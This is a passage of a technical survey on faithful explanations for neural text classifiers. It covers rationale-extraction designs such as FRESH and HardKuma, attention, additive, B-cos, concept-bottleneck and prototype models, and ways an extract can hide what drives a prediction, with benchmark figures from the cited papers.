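where θ stands for the selector's parameters and p(z | x) for the probability of the mask given the text. Training draws a few masks, runs the predictor on each, multiplies each cost by the gradient of that mask's log-probability, and averages the results. The predictor learns from the same masks in the ordinary way.

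The slope estimate is right on average but noisy. Take a text of one word that the selector picks with probability q = 0.5, where the cost is 0.1 with the word and 0.9 without it. The expected cost is 0.9 − 0.8q, so its slope is −0.8 and training should raise q. A single draw gives an estimate of 0.2 if it includes the word and −1.8 if it doesn't. These average −0.8, but the first, which occurs in half of the draws, lowers q. In a longer text, the update to each word's probability also reflects how the selection of other words affected the cost.

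The method nevertheless worked on beer reviews. Annotators had marked which sentences in about 1,000 reviews discuss which aspect of the beer. When the model predicted the rating for appearance, 96.3% of the words it selected came from sentences about appearance. The figures were 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate. Selecting the words with the largest attention weights gave 80.6%, 88.4% and 65.3% respectively. These percentages measure plausibility, since they compare the extracts with human judgement. Lei and colleagues had first kept only reviews in which the ratings for different aspects diverged, because the ratings were otherwise so strongly correlated that a model could have predicted one from remarks about another. Without this filter, a model might have predicted the smell rating accurately from an extract about taste, and that extract would still have been a faithful explanation.

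Extracts were also tested on a technical forum, where the task was to find earlier questions similar to a new one. Extracts of about a third of a question's words scored 55.6 for retrieval, compared with 53.0 for the full body and 60.0 for the title. Discarding words can therefore help when many of them are irrelevant, although the titles people wrote did better than the learned extracts.

### Masks that training can differentiate

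Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replaced the yes-or-no draw with a number that is often exactly 0 or exactly 1 but can fall in between. For each word, the selector outputs two positive numbers, a and b, which set the shape of a distribution. The software then draws u evenly between 0 and 1 and computes

$$k = \left(1 - (1-u)^{1/b}\right)^{1/a}, \qquad t = l + (r - l)\,k, \qquad z = \min(1, \max(0, t)).$$

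k lies between 0 and 1. The next step stretches that range slightly, for example to between l = −0.1 and r = 1.1, and the last step produces z by setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With this example range and a and b both 0.5, z is exactly 0 in about 16% of draws and exactly 1 in about 21%. The predictor receives each word's embedding multiplied by that word's z. The method is called HardKuma, after the Kumaraswamy distribution from which k is drawn.

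All the randomness is in u, which does not depend on the selector, so training can differentiate z with respect to a and b. The selector therefore learns, for each word, whether letting more of it through would have reduced the error, whereas REINFORCE supplies only one loss value for the entire mask. The formula also gives the exact probability that z is 0, and hence the expected share of selected words. A developer can set a target, such as 10% of the text, and training adjusts the penalty until the model selects about that much.

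With extracts of about the same length, Bastings and colleagues raised the precision on beer reviews to 98.1% for appearance, 96.8% for smell and 89.8% for palate. They also classified film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) into five grades of sentiment. Selecting about 40% of the words gave 45.8% accuracy, compared with 42.2% for masks trained with REINFORCE and 47.4% for the full text.

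Even after training, some words can have a fractional z, so they reach the predictor at reduced strength. An accurate display of the rationale must include these words too. A word with z = 0 reaches the predictor as a row of zeros, which reveals that a word was there but not which one.

### Training the parts one after another

Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, found both methods hard to train with BERT. The models often selected the whole text or nothing. The method of Lei and colleagues needed a search over penalty settings for each dataset, and even with the settings fixed, its score on SST ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 across five random seeds. Jain and colleagues therefore proposed FRESH (Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding), which does not pass a gradient through a selection.

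FRESH starts with a support model, an ordinary classifier that developers train on full texts but use only to score tokens, by its attention weights, its gradients or any other attribution method. An extractor then uses the scores to select an extract of fixed length, either the highest-scoring tokens wherever they occur or the contiguous passage with the highest total score. The extractor can apply this rule directly or be a network trained to imitate it. Developers then train a new predictor on the extracts and their labels. For a new text, the support model scores the tokens, the extractor selects the extract, and the predictor classifies only that extract, without using the support model's own predicted label.

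### What the extract guarantees

In all these models, the predictor receives only the extract, so replacing unselected tokens cannot change its output as long as the selector still returns the same extract. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) call this property "certification of exclusion" in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*. It follows from the architecture, so it holds for every input, however complicated the predictor is, and does not need to be tested.

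Changing a word outside the extract is guaranteed to leave the label unchanged only if the selector still picks the same extract. Suppose the selector picks "superb" from "superb brilliant film". If "brilliant" is changed to "dreadful", the predictor would still give "superb" the same label, but the selector reads the entire text and might now pick "dreadful" instead. The guarantee covers only the step from extract to label, and it does not stop a selector from signalling the label through its choice of tokens.

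FRESH keeps the guarantee even when the scores that chose the extract are unfaithful, because the scores are meant to explain the support model, while the extract explains a separate model, the predictor. Suppose the small classifier were the support model and its gradients were used to choose one word. All three words of "superb brilliant film" score 0, so the software might break the tie by choosing "film". That word is a wrong explanation of the support model, but it is all the predictor receives, so the predictor's label depends on no other word in the review.

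Poor scores therefore reduce accuracy instead of faithfulness. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) trained FRESH models on IMDB film reviews, keeping only 2% of each text. The models' F1, a measure of accuracy that here gives every label equal weight, was 87.9 with extracts selected using attention weights multiplied by their gradients, and 59.7 with extracts selected using integrated gradients. A classifier given the full text scored 91.1. The exclusion guarantee is equally strong for both kinds of extract. Losing accuracy instead of faithfulness is a practical advantage, because developers can measure accuracy on held-out texts but have no direct measure of faithfulness.

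The guarantee holds only if the predictor processes the selected words from scratch. Jain and colleagues point out that a network like BERT represents each word with numbers that may already contain information from every other word in the text. If the selector passed on those numbers instead of the words, the predictor could receive information about words outside the rationale.

### The price in accuracy

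Jain and colleagues compared the methods on five datasets, using BERT or a closely related model throughout. The table shows the average F1 of each method's best variant over several random seeds.

| Dataset and task | Share of text kept | Full text | FRESH | Lei et al. | Bastings et al. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST: sentiment of sentences, two labels | 20% | .90 | .81 | .74 | .60 |
| AGNews: topic of news items | 20% | .94 | .91 | .92 | .77 |
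| Evidence Inference: results of medical trials | 10% | .73 | .68 | .53 | .50 |
| Movies: sentiment of film reviews | 30% | .95 | .94 | .87 | – |
| MultiRC: whether an answer is right | 20% | .68 | .67 | .64 | .44 |

FRESH scored between 0.01 and 0.09 lower than a classifier given the full text. The largest drop was on SST, where the average sentence has 17 words and the predictor received about three of them. The small drop on Movies is less surprising, because 30% of the average review is more than 200 words. FRESH's scores also varied much less between seeds than those of the method of Lei and colleagues, and on SST they ranged from 0.80 to 0.82.

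The table slightly overstates FRESH's performance because it uses the best variant for each dataset. The variant with attention scores and scattered tokens matches the table on SST, AGNews and Movies, but scores 0.66 on Evidence Inference and 0.63 on MultiRC. The comparison also puts HardKuma at a disadvantage, because Bastings and colleagues designed it with recurrent networks, an older type that processes words in sequence. Using a recurrent network, Chrysostomou and Aletras got an F1 of 77.6 from HardKuma on the two-label version of SST, compared with 81.7 when the same kind of network read the full text. However, their model kept 57% of the words, so the result is not directly comparable with the score of 0.60 with 20% of the words.

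How much text a classifier needs depends on the task. *Why do you think that?* (Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych, 2020) presents a model that bases its label on a single sentence. It predicts a label from each sentence separately and outputs the one it is most confident in. During training, sentences with more confident predictions count for more in the total error, so the model learns to be confident when a sentence is enough to classify from. On FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia, it scored an F1 of 90.1, compared with 90.2 for BERT with the whole document.

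On MultiRC, where annotators found that every question needs at least two sentences, the one-sentence model reached 66.8% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for BERT. BERT's score is therefore weak evidence that it combines sentences as the task intends.

On film reviews, the same model had an F1 of only 53.3, compared with 90.1 for BERT. Glockner and colleagues explain that reviews discuss both good and bad points, so a single review contains strong evidence for both labels. When they also trained the model on sentences that people had marked as rationales, its F1 rose to 85.6. One sentence is therefore often enough to classify a review, but the model could not learn which sentence to select from the labels alone.

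### Whether people can use the extracts

Jain and colleagues also asked three paid annotators to label each of 100 test items from Movies and 100 from MultiRC, using the extract alone. On the film reviews, the majority answer was right 92% of the time with contiguous extracts from FRESH, 88% with those from the method of Lei and colleagues, and 99% with passages that people had chosen.

But a random contiguous passage of the same length gave 84%, so most of the success on reviews does not depend on careful selection. On MultiRC, FRESH's contiguous extracts gave 69% and random passages gave 65%. The study provides only modest evidence that FRESH finds what a human reader would need. It does not test faithfulness, which FRESH has by design.

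The annotators preferred contiguous text. On MultiRC, they rated FRESH's contiguous passages 3.68 out of 5 for readability and its scattered tokens 2.50. Contiguous extracts need not reduce accuracy much, since the best contiguous variant matched or beat the best scattered one on every dataset except AGNews.

### Text from new domains

A selector that has learned which words matter in restaurant reviews might miss the important words in a film review. Chrysostomou and Aletras investigated this by training models on each of six review datasets and testing them, without retraining, on two of the others, for 12 pairings in total.

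HardKuma's F1 was not significantly different from that of a recurrent network given the full text in 9 of the 12 pairings. Averaged over all the pairings, its F1 was 2.2 points lower than the full-text network's, a slightly smaller gap than the 2.6 points on its own domains. Chrysostomou and Aletras conclude that such models remain usable on new domains. The significance tests are weak support for this, because each score comes from only five training runs. In one pairing, even a 6.2-point difference in HardKuma's favour was not significant.

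FRESH did less well relative to its full-text counterpart, BERT. Their scores were statistically indistinguishable in 5 of the 12 pairings. When FRESH chose extracts using attention weights multiplied by gradients, usually the best method, it scored an average of 2.9 points below BERT on the domains it was trained on and 5.4 points below on new ones. Much of that increase comes from one pairing, in which models trained on Yelp reviews of businesses were tested on the short film-review sentences of SST. BERT scored 86.8 and FRESH 59.3. But FRESH still beat HardKuma in 11 of the 12 pairings because BERT is a stronger classifier than a recurrent network, so the choice between the two designs depends partly on which networks they use.

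The amount of text that HardKuma's selector kept also depended on its training data. It selected 57% of an SST sentence when trained on SST, but only 14% when trained on Yelp. The exclusion guarantee holds for both extracts, though the Yelp model's extract is more likely to omit information needed for the prediction.

Post-hoc explanations have a different problem when the domain changes. Chrysostomou and Aletras measured comprehensiveness, the fall in the predicted label's probability when the highest-scoring tokens are erased. It was often higher on new domains, although they had expected it to be lower. One method they tested, DeepLift, scores tokens by comparing the network's internal activity on the text with its activity on a blank input. For a classifier trained on Yelp, the tokens DeepLift chose had a comprehensiveness of 0.16 on Yelp, 0.21 on SST and 0.23 on IMDB. These scores make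 the explanations appear more faithful on unfamiliar text.

But randomly chosen tokens scored 0.12, 0.17 and 0.19 on the same datasets. DeepLift beat them by 0.04 each time, so the classifier had simply become more sensitive to erasure of any kind. In some pairings, random tokens did as well as or better than several attribution methods. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend reporting a random baseline and trusting a method on new domains only if it beats that baseline.

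They also checked whether the methods with the best erasure scores produced the best extracts for FRESH. Only 4 of the 36 correlations were significant. Each correlation covered only five methods, so a real relationship could easily have gone undetected. Even so, a developer cannot rely on erasure scores to choose the method for FRESH.

### Recent models

Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, replaced the recurrent networks in several older designs with BERT, a stronger network, and found that the extracts got worse. In Lei and colleagues' design, the extracts' agreement with human annotations for beer aroma fell from an F1 of 44.9 to 32.0. Yuan and colleagues trace this to BERT's last layers, where the numbers representing different words become so similar that they are hard for a selector to tell apart.

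Their remedy is to select words with BERT's lower layers and classify with its upper layers. On the appearance of beers, this model was right 85.6% of the time with about 10% of the text, 86.3% with 20% and 87.5% with 30%, so tripling the length of the extract added only about two points. The comparison doesn't include a full-text classifier, so it is unknown how much accuracy is lost by using an extract. The guarantee that the classifier uses only the selected words also needs checking in this design. In the formula, the predictor's input is the selected words, but the upper layers of a divided BERT would normally receive the output of the lower layers, which already mixes in information from unselected words.

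*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) reports full-text scores for comparison. On film reviews, a standard classifier had an F1 of 0.965 and the two-part design of Lei and colleagues 0.930. On INAS, a set of scientific abstracts labelled by the hypothesis they address, the scores were 0.776 and 0.753. Three later variants of the design scored 0.010 to 0.015 lower than the standard classifier on film reviews and 0.073 to 0.158 lower on INAS. The film-review test set has only about 200 reviews, so the original design's loss of 0.035 amounts to about seven reviews, and scores on INAS vary noticeably between training runs. Still, every model that classified from an extract scored below the standard classifier on both datasets.

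Brinner and Zarrieß avoid the loss in performance with a model that classifies the full text instead of an extract and scores the tokens in the same pass. Training rewards the model when the high-scoring tokens alone lead to the correct label and the remaining tokens do not. It scored 0.975 on film reviews and 0.777 on INAS, and the researchers attribute its small lead over the standard classifier to chance variation in training. However, because the model uses the full text to decide the label, there is no guarantee that only the rationale influenced the decision, so the rationales need the same faithfulness tests as post-hoc explanations.

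## Other designs that build the explanation into the computation

In a select-then-predict model, we know exactly which words the predictor receives, but the model has to discard the rest of the text. Other designs let the classifier use every word but constrain how it combines them, so that the numbers it computes to predict the label also serve as the explanation. Those numbers can be hard to interpret, as researchers found with attention weights.

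### Attention weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested the once common view that attention weights are a built-in explanation. In most of the networks they studied, an encoder reads the text in both directions and turns each token t into a row of numbers h_t, its hidden state. The attention component gives each hidden state a weight α_t. The weights sum to 1, and the output depends on the weighted sum of the hidden states:

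$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big),$$

where θ is a row of learned numbers and σ converts the result into a probability. It is tempting to read α_t as the importance of word t.

Jain and Wallace first compared how attention ranks words with how gradients and occlusion rank them, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On SST, attention's average correlation was about 0.39 with gradients and 0.34 with occlusion. On classifying newsgroup posts as hockey or baseball, both averages were around 0.1. Gradients and occlusion generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

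They then changed the attention weights of trained models and left the hidden states alone. In one negative film review, the model attended mostly to "waste" and gave the positive label a probability of 0.01. Concentrating the weights on "was" instead also gave 0.01, and shuffling them at random typically moved the output by only 0.006. For many texts in every classification dataset, they found very different weights that changed the output by no more than 0.01. The main exception was recognising diabetes in hospital discharge summaries, where a few words are decisive and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

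Jain and Wallace suspect the encoder is the cause, because each hidden state may already contain information from the entire text. For example, if θ · h_t were −4.6 for every token, any set of attention weights would give a weighted average of −4.6 and an output of 0.01. When they used an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on SST rose to 0.69.

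Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that nobody had shown a model that would produce these alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the component that computes them and searched for alternatives separately for each text. An average IMDB review has 179 weights, so there are many ways to change them while preserving a single output.

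Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete models to imitate the original model's outputs on all texts while attending to different words. This was harder, but it worked. On IMDB, one such model had an F1 of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original. Its attention differed from the original's by 0.615 on a scale where 0.69 means no overlap.

They also tested whether the original weights contain useful information. They trained a simpler network that processes each word on its own, either with weights imposed from elsewhere or with weights it learned itself. Its F1 on IMDB was 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.888 with its own, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the imitator's. So the original weights do pick out words that help with the task. On two news datasets, however, the original model did almost as well when every word had the same weight, and Wiegreffe and Pinter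 dropped them because attention cannot explain much when a model hardly depends on it.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that alternative weights exist for some tasks, and that this should worry anyone looking to attention for "one true, faithful interpretation", but they maintain that attention can still provide a plausible explanation. Neither paper shows that attention is always unfaithful. A model that imitates another's outputs with different attention weights may reach those outputs in a different way. But the experiments do show that a large weight on a word does not establish that the output depends on that word.

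*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions the use of attention to get faithful token scores, since saliency methods are designed to produce them. Jain and Wiegreffe went on to work together on FRESH, which does not need faithful scores.

### Scores that add up to the output

A linear bag-of-words model has no encoder to mix the words. It stores one weight per word in its vocabulary, adds up the weights of the words in the text, and converts the total, called a logit, into a probability. Suppose the weights are 1.8 for "superb", 1.4 for "brilliant" and 0 for "film", with a constant of −1. Then "superb brilliant film" has the logit

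$$z = -1 + 1.8 + 1.4 + 0 = 2.2,$$

and the probability of the positive label is 1/(1 + e^{−2.2}), or 0.90. The weights are a complete explanation. Occlusion, Shapley values and integrated gradients from an empty text, applied to the logit, all return 1.8, 1.4 and 0, because the methods can only disagree when words interact.

The sum is exact for the logit but not for the probability. Deleting "superb" lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.60. If "brilliant" is already gone, deleting "superb" lowers it from 0.69 to 0.27, a larger drop from the same weight of 1.8. The model also cannot treat "favorite" differently in "used to be my favorite", since each word adds the same amount wherever it occurs.

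Neural additive models relax part of this restriction. *Explainable Automatic Grading with Neural Additive Models* (2024) describes them as models that give each input feature its own neural network and add up the outputs, so each feature can have an effect of any shape but still cannot interact with the others.

K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson (2025), in *Additive Large Language Models for Semi-Structured Text*, apply the idea to documents that come in parts, such as the eight sections of a hospital admission note. Their model, CALM, runs a language model on each section x_i separately, computes a contribution ℓ_i from the result, and averages the M contributions:

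$$z = b + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \ell_i(x_i).$$

Changing one section cannot alter another section's contribution, because the language model never reads two sections together.

K and colleagues predicted whether intensive-care patients would die in hospital, and measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing would score about 0.10 on this task. With the largest of seven language models, an ordinary classifier scored 0.532 and CALM scored 0.496. On average, CALM scored about 0.03 lower. On a second task, predicting death within 30 days of discharge, CALM scored slightly higher than the ordinary classifier with all four language models tested.

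A second version, CALM², adds a term for each pair of sections, or 28 terms for eight sections. K and colleagues report that it outperforms CALM, but it did so in only 10 of the 20 combinations of language model and settings they list.

The sum is exact, but a language model computes each term, and the design does not show how. A reader can see that CALM assigned different risks to the entries "Room air" and "Room air (RA)", which mean the same thing, but cannot see why.

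The size of a contribution can also mislead. If one section's contribution rose by 1 for every patient and another's fell by 1, no prediction would change. The general formula for neural additive models prevents this by requiring each feature's effect to average zero, but CALM's formula has no such condition. K and colleagues rank sections by the average size of their contributions, and "Allergies" was one of the two most influential for predicting death. The model may have found something informative in those entries, or the section may add a similar amount for everyone.

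### Networks that act as one linear map

Additive models keep the parts of a text separate, so their output is an exact sum of the parts' contributions. In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) get such a sum from BERT and similar networks, which combine all the words. For a given input x, such a network's output is approximately W(x)x + b(x), where the matrix W and the constant b both depend on the input. The W(x)x term can be divided among the tokens, but b(x) belongs to no particular token.

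Wang and colleagues therefore remove every constant term from the network, along with the activation functions in its final component. They also replace each ordinary product of weights w and input x with

$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \hat{w}^{\top}x \cdot |\cos(x, \hat{w})|^{B-1},$$

where ŵ is w rescaled to length 1, and the cosine measures how closely the input and the weights point in the same direction. With B = 1.5 and an input of length 1, a cosine of 0.9 gives 0.85, while a cosine of 0.25 gives only 0.125. Training therefore favours weights that closely match useful patterns, which should leave less of the score on irrelevant words.

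Each layer now multiplies its input by a matrix that depends on that input. This includes the attention layers, whose weights act as coefficients once computed. Multiplying these matrices together gives a single matrix for the whole network. A token's score is its embedding multiplied by the matching part of that matrix, and the scores add up exactly to the logit.

Scores that add up exactly to the output can still divide the credit between words in more than one way. Suppose a network computes 2g(1 − 2n), where g is 1 if "good" is present and n is 1 if "not" is present. For "not good", the output is −2. We can treat this as g times a coefficient of −2, which gives "good" a score of −2 and "not" a score of 0. But the same function equals 2g − 4gn, which can be read as 2 for "good" and −4 for "not", also a total of −2. The first pair of scores makes "not" appear irrelevant, although deleting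 it would change the output to +2. B-cos scores divide the credit in the first way when they treat attention weights as coefficients, so a word gets no credit for redirecting attention between other words.

Accuracy on IMDB fell from 94.1% for ordinary BERT to 89.9% for the B-cos version, and 20 rounds of additional pretraining raised it to 91.8%. On HateXplain, a hate speech dataset, accuracy fell from 80.8% to 78.6%, and on AG News it fell by about one point.

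The B-cos explanations had high comprehensiveness. The table gives it in percentage points, averaged over erasing between 10% and 90% of the tokens.

| Model | Explanation | AG News | IMDB | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | best post-hoc method | 52.2 | 58.3 | 44.9 |
| B-cos BERT | best post-hoc method | 58.0 | 70.1 | 44.9 |
| B-cos BERT | B-cos scores | 64.2 | 75.3 | 59.7 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise the average lead of 14.6 points over the best post-hoc methods on ordinary BERT. Part of this lead may come from a difference between the models, since LIME's comprehensiveness on IMDB also rose from 51.5 to 70.1 when they applied it to B-cos BERT instead. Comparing methods within B-cos BERT is fairer, and there B-cos scores still beat the best post-hoc method on all three datasets, by an average of 8.7 points.

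The redesign can also change what the model learns. In the HateXplain test set, 49% of the texts containing the word "black" were labeled toxic. Ordinary BERT predicted toxic for 53% of them, B-cos BERT for 57%, and B-cos BERT with B raised to 2.5 for 74%. Wang and colleagues argue that better explanations make such biases easier to find, but a developer would still have to correct them.

### Concept bottlenecks

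A heat-map shows which words mattered but not how the model interpreted them. A concept bottleneck model first scores the text on a list of named concepts and then computes the label from those scores alone. *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) gives the example of a restaurant review, where the concept "Food" can be positive, negative or unknown.

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, build such models without human concept labels. They ask ChatGPT to list concepts typical of each label, which gave 248 concepts for Yelp reviews. A separate model that measures similarity of meaning then scores every training text against every concept. A correction step sets a score to zero if it is negative or if the concept belongs to a different label from the text's own. Sun and colleagues train a language model to reproduce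 the corrected scores, with one artificial neuron per concept. Finally, they train a linear layer on the neurons' activations A_j, with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero. The logit for label i is

$$z_i = b_i + \sum_j W_{ij} A_j(x),$$

so W_ij A_j is exactly what concept j contributes.

On four datasets, the model's accuracy ranged from 0.6 points below an ordinary classifier's to 0.3 points above it. Users can also edit the model. When Sun and colleagues switched off the neuron for the concept "Overpriced", the model's predictions for 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. Another language model judged that 2,162 of these reviews (79%) complained about the price. The neuron evidently responds to prices, but the other 564 reviews suggest that it may respond to other things too.

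The linear layer is transparent, but a neural network still computes each concept score, and a neuron's name is only a claim about what the neuron detects. Sun and colleagues support the names with a human study of what they call faithfulness. Raters judged how well each name fitted the texts that activated its neuron most, and gave an average of 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for an earlier approach. These ratings are evidence about the names only for those texts. In a second task, raters chose the better of two explanations, which measures plausibility.

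### Concept leakage

A concept score can carry information unrelated to the concept's name. Suppose that every review in a dataset mentions food, so the concept "mentions food" is useless for predicting the label. A model might still score it 0.9 for positive reviews and 0.7 for negative ones. Both scores correctly indicate that the review mentions food, but a linear layer with a weight of 20 and a constant of −16 turns them into logits of 2 and −2, which separate the labels perfectly. The explanation for a positive review would then be that "mentions food" contributed 18, which is arithmetically correct but makes no sense as an explanation, because the negative reviews mention food too.

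Researchers call this leakage. *CBM-Bench* (2026) measures it for each concept as

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0, \frac{I(c_i, y) - I(c_i^*, y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

where I(c_i, y) is how much information the model's concept score gives about the label, I(c_i*, y) is how much the true concept gives, and H(y) is the uncertainty about the label to begin with. In the food example, the true concept gives no information and the score gives all of it, so the measure is 1.

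Leakage can occur even when concept predictions are accurate. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" to help it predict "male". Since leakage does not lower accuracy, developers can easily miss it. Correcting the concept scores by hand can expose it. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) explains that if correct concepts make the predictions worse, the model must have been using information that the correction destroyed.

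Leakage often occurs through continuous scores, as *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) showed. Rounding each score to 0 or 1 would prevent this leakage in the food example, because both kinds of review would score 1. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that do this, but rounding also discards legitimate differences of degree. Some designs let the label predictor use unrestricted information about the input alongside the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts these bypasses as another source of leakage.

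The correction step in Sun and colleagues' method could encourage leakage because it uses the label. If a positive review complains about the price, the training target for "Overpriced" becomes zero, since that concept belongs to the negative label. The neuron therefore learns something closer to "overpriced, in a negative review". The correction raised accuracy by about 3.6 points on average. Sun and colleagues credit this to fixing wrong concept scores, but it could also come from putting label information into the targets, and the accuracy figures do not distinguish between the two. In image classification, *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found strong leakage through continuous activations in the label-free concept bottleneck model, the source of the similarity function Sun and colleagues use in training.

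In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) train a bottleneck without named concepts. Their model learns dimensions from several layers of a language model, and other language models then name each dimension from the phrases that activate it most. On a task with 28 emotion labels, the model's F1 was 0.459, compared with 0.523 for an ordinary classifier. Starting from a network already trained on the task raised it to 0.509. To check that the dimensions matter, they set the most influential ones to zero and compare the effect with zeroing the same number of randomly chosen dimensions. They note that a large difference shows that the predictions rely on the influential dimensions, but not that each one is a clean concept.

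### Prototypes

Prototype models explain a label by comparing the text with stored examples, so they need no concept names. The model learns a set of prototypes, each a row of numbers in the same form as the encoder's representation of a text, and computes a new text's label from its similarity to each prototype. *Proto-lm* (2023) makes each prototype readable by finding the training text of the same class with the nearest representation. *Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification through Prototype Learning* (2024) compares prototypes with passages of the input instead, so a user can also see which passage matched. According to *Language Model Meets Prototypes* (2024), existing prototype classifiers for text perform worse than the black boxes they are based on.

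The design guarantees that the label depends on the text only through its similarities to the prototypes. But the encoder determines which texts count as similar, and it may place two reviews close together because both praise the acting, because both are short, or for a reason no reader would guess. The displayed example may also only approximate the prototype. Unless the software replaces the prototype with the representation of the training text it displays, the model compares the new review with a point that corresponds to no actual text, and the user sees only the training text nearest to that point.

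## What the guarantee of an extract leaves unexplained

In a select-then-predict model, the guarantee that text outside the extract has no influence applies only to the predictor. The selector may have inferred the label before choosing the extract.

*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that exploits this gap. A black-box classifier reads the whole text and predicts a label. The selector then passes on the first word if the label is positive and the first two words if it is negative. The predictor learns to recover the label from the extract, which only requires counting the words. For example, the model extracts "This" from "This movie is great. I love it." and answers positive, while it extracts "This movie" from "This movie is dull." and answers negative.

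The model can be as accurate as its black box, and the guarantee holds, because the predictor received only "This" in the first case. But "This" is not a reason to call a review positive, and the extract doesn't show the real reason, which is somewhere in the black box.

These extracts are obviously odd, so Zheng and colleagues also describe a disguised version, in which the selector passes on the three most positive words in the text if the black box predicts positive, and the three most negative otherwise. A developer could then train a single network to imitate the black box and the selector together. The result would look like any other select-then-predict model and produce sensible extracts. But for a review with both praise and complaints, the hidden prediction would determine which of the two the predictor received, and the extract would not show how the model had weighed them.

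### Codes that training can favour

Training might unintentionally produce something similar to the word-counting model. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, prove that such a model can be optimal when a selector and a predictor train together with a penalty for each selected word. If the text fully determines the label and has at least as many positions as there are labels, the optimal model selects at most one word. The selector can assign a position to each label, and the predictor can infer the label from the selected position.

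The training objective of Lei and colleagues shows why. Suppose the label of "superb brilliant film" depended on both words of praise. A faithful extract would include both and add a penalty of 2λ₁ + λ₂. The selector could instead signal the label by position, selecting the first word of positive reviews and the last word of negative ones. This code would add only λ₁ + λ₂, with no loss of accuracy if the selector can classify the text. The penalty that keeps explanations short therefore favors the code over the faithful extract.

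The proof assumes that a mask symbol replaces each unselected word, so the predictor can tell where the selected word was. Removing the mask symbols would hide its position, but the number and choice of words could still carry a code.

Training does not always find the optimum, but sometimes it comes close. Jethani and colleagues trained an existing method, L2X, to classify images of handwritten digits from one selected pixel, and it was right 96.0% of the time. A single pixel cannot identify a digit, so the selector must have classified the image itself and encoded the answer in the pixel's position.

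An extract can also omit something important when the selector has not decided the label. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. An abnormal level of troponin, a sign of heart injury, makes cardiac imaging the informative test, while a normal level makes a chest X-ray more informative. A selector could use the troponin level to choose the relevant test and pass on only that test. The predictor could infer from the type of test whether the troponin level was normal. Troponin would then never appear in an explanation, although it mattered for every patient.

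### Trojan explanations

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an extract a Trojan explanation if it carries information in a form its readers would not expect. The selector might encode the label in the pattern of positions it selects, or in an arbitrary feature, such as commas for one class and full stops for another. It might also remove the evidence for every class but one, so that the predictor chooses that class by default. Concept leakage is a similar problem in which a concept score carries the extra information.

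To test whether existing models allow this, Jacovi and Goldberg trained other classifiers to predict a model's label without access to the words of its extract. Some received only the mask, which records the positions of the selected words. Others received only the extract's length and its counts of capital letters and certain punctuation marks. The table gives the percentage of labels they predicted correctly.

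| Information available | AGNews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| None (random guessing) | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| Mask from Lei et al. | 41.4 | 69.1 |
| Mask from FRESH | 35.4 | 54.2 |
| Counts from the full text | 41.4 | 51.2 |
| Counts from the extract of Lei et al. | 46.8 | 57.8 |
| Counts from the FRESH extract | 43.3 | 52.5 |

The masks and the counts both contain information about the label, and the counts are more informative for the extract than for the full text. On reports of medical trials, however, the mask from Lei and colleagues' model predicted the label about as well as guessing (33.5% compared with 33.3%).

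As Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, these results do not show that the predictors use such signals. If satisfied reviewers tend to give their verdict at the end and dissatisfied ones at the start, a selector that simply selects the verdict will also produce masks that reveal the label. FRESH's extractor gets no reward for helping the predictor, so training does not encourage it to develop a code. Its masks still predict the label better than guessing, which suggests that part of the signal arises without any code. But a predictor trained on these extracts could still learn to use the signal, and the guarantee does not rule this out.

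### Dominant selectors

An extract can mislead even when the predictor uses its words in their ordinary sense. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a model that classifies the review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it assigns a negative label and then passes on "disappointed", which leads the predictor to label the review negative too. If "Hawaii" replaced "Iran", the model would label the review positive. The label therefore depends on a word that the user never sees, while the extract makes the error look like an innocent misreading of "disappointed".

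Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector. Unlike a Trojan explanation, it puts no code in the extract that an inspection could uncover. Efforts to make extracts more plausible may even encourage it. People who mark the important words in a review would avoid giving "Iran" as a reason, so training a selector on their annotations encourages it to use the word without including it in the extract.

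This matters to someone who wants to dispute a decision. In another of their examples, a long review of a book holder praises its sturdiness and complains about its price, but the extract is only the word "nice". A user who suspects that the model ignored the sturdiness, or gave it too much weight, cannot tell from the extract.

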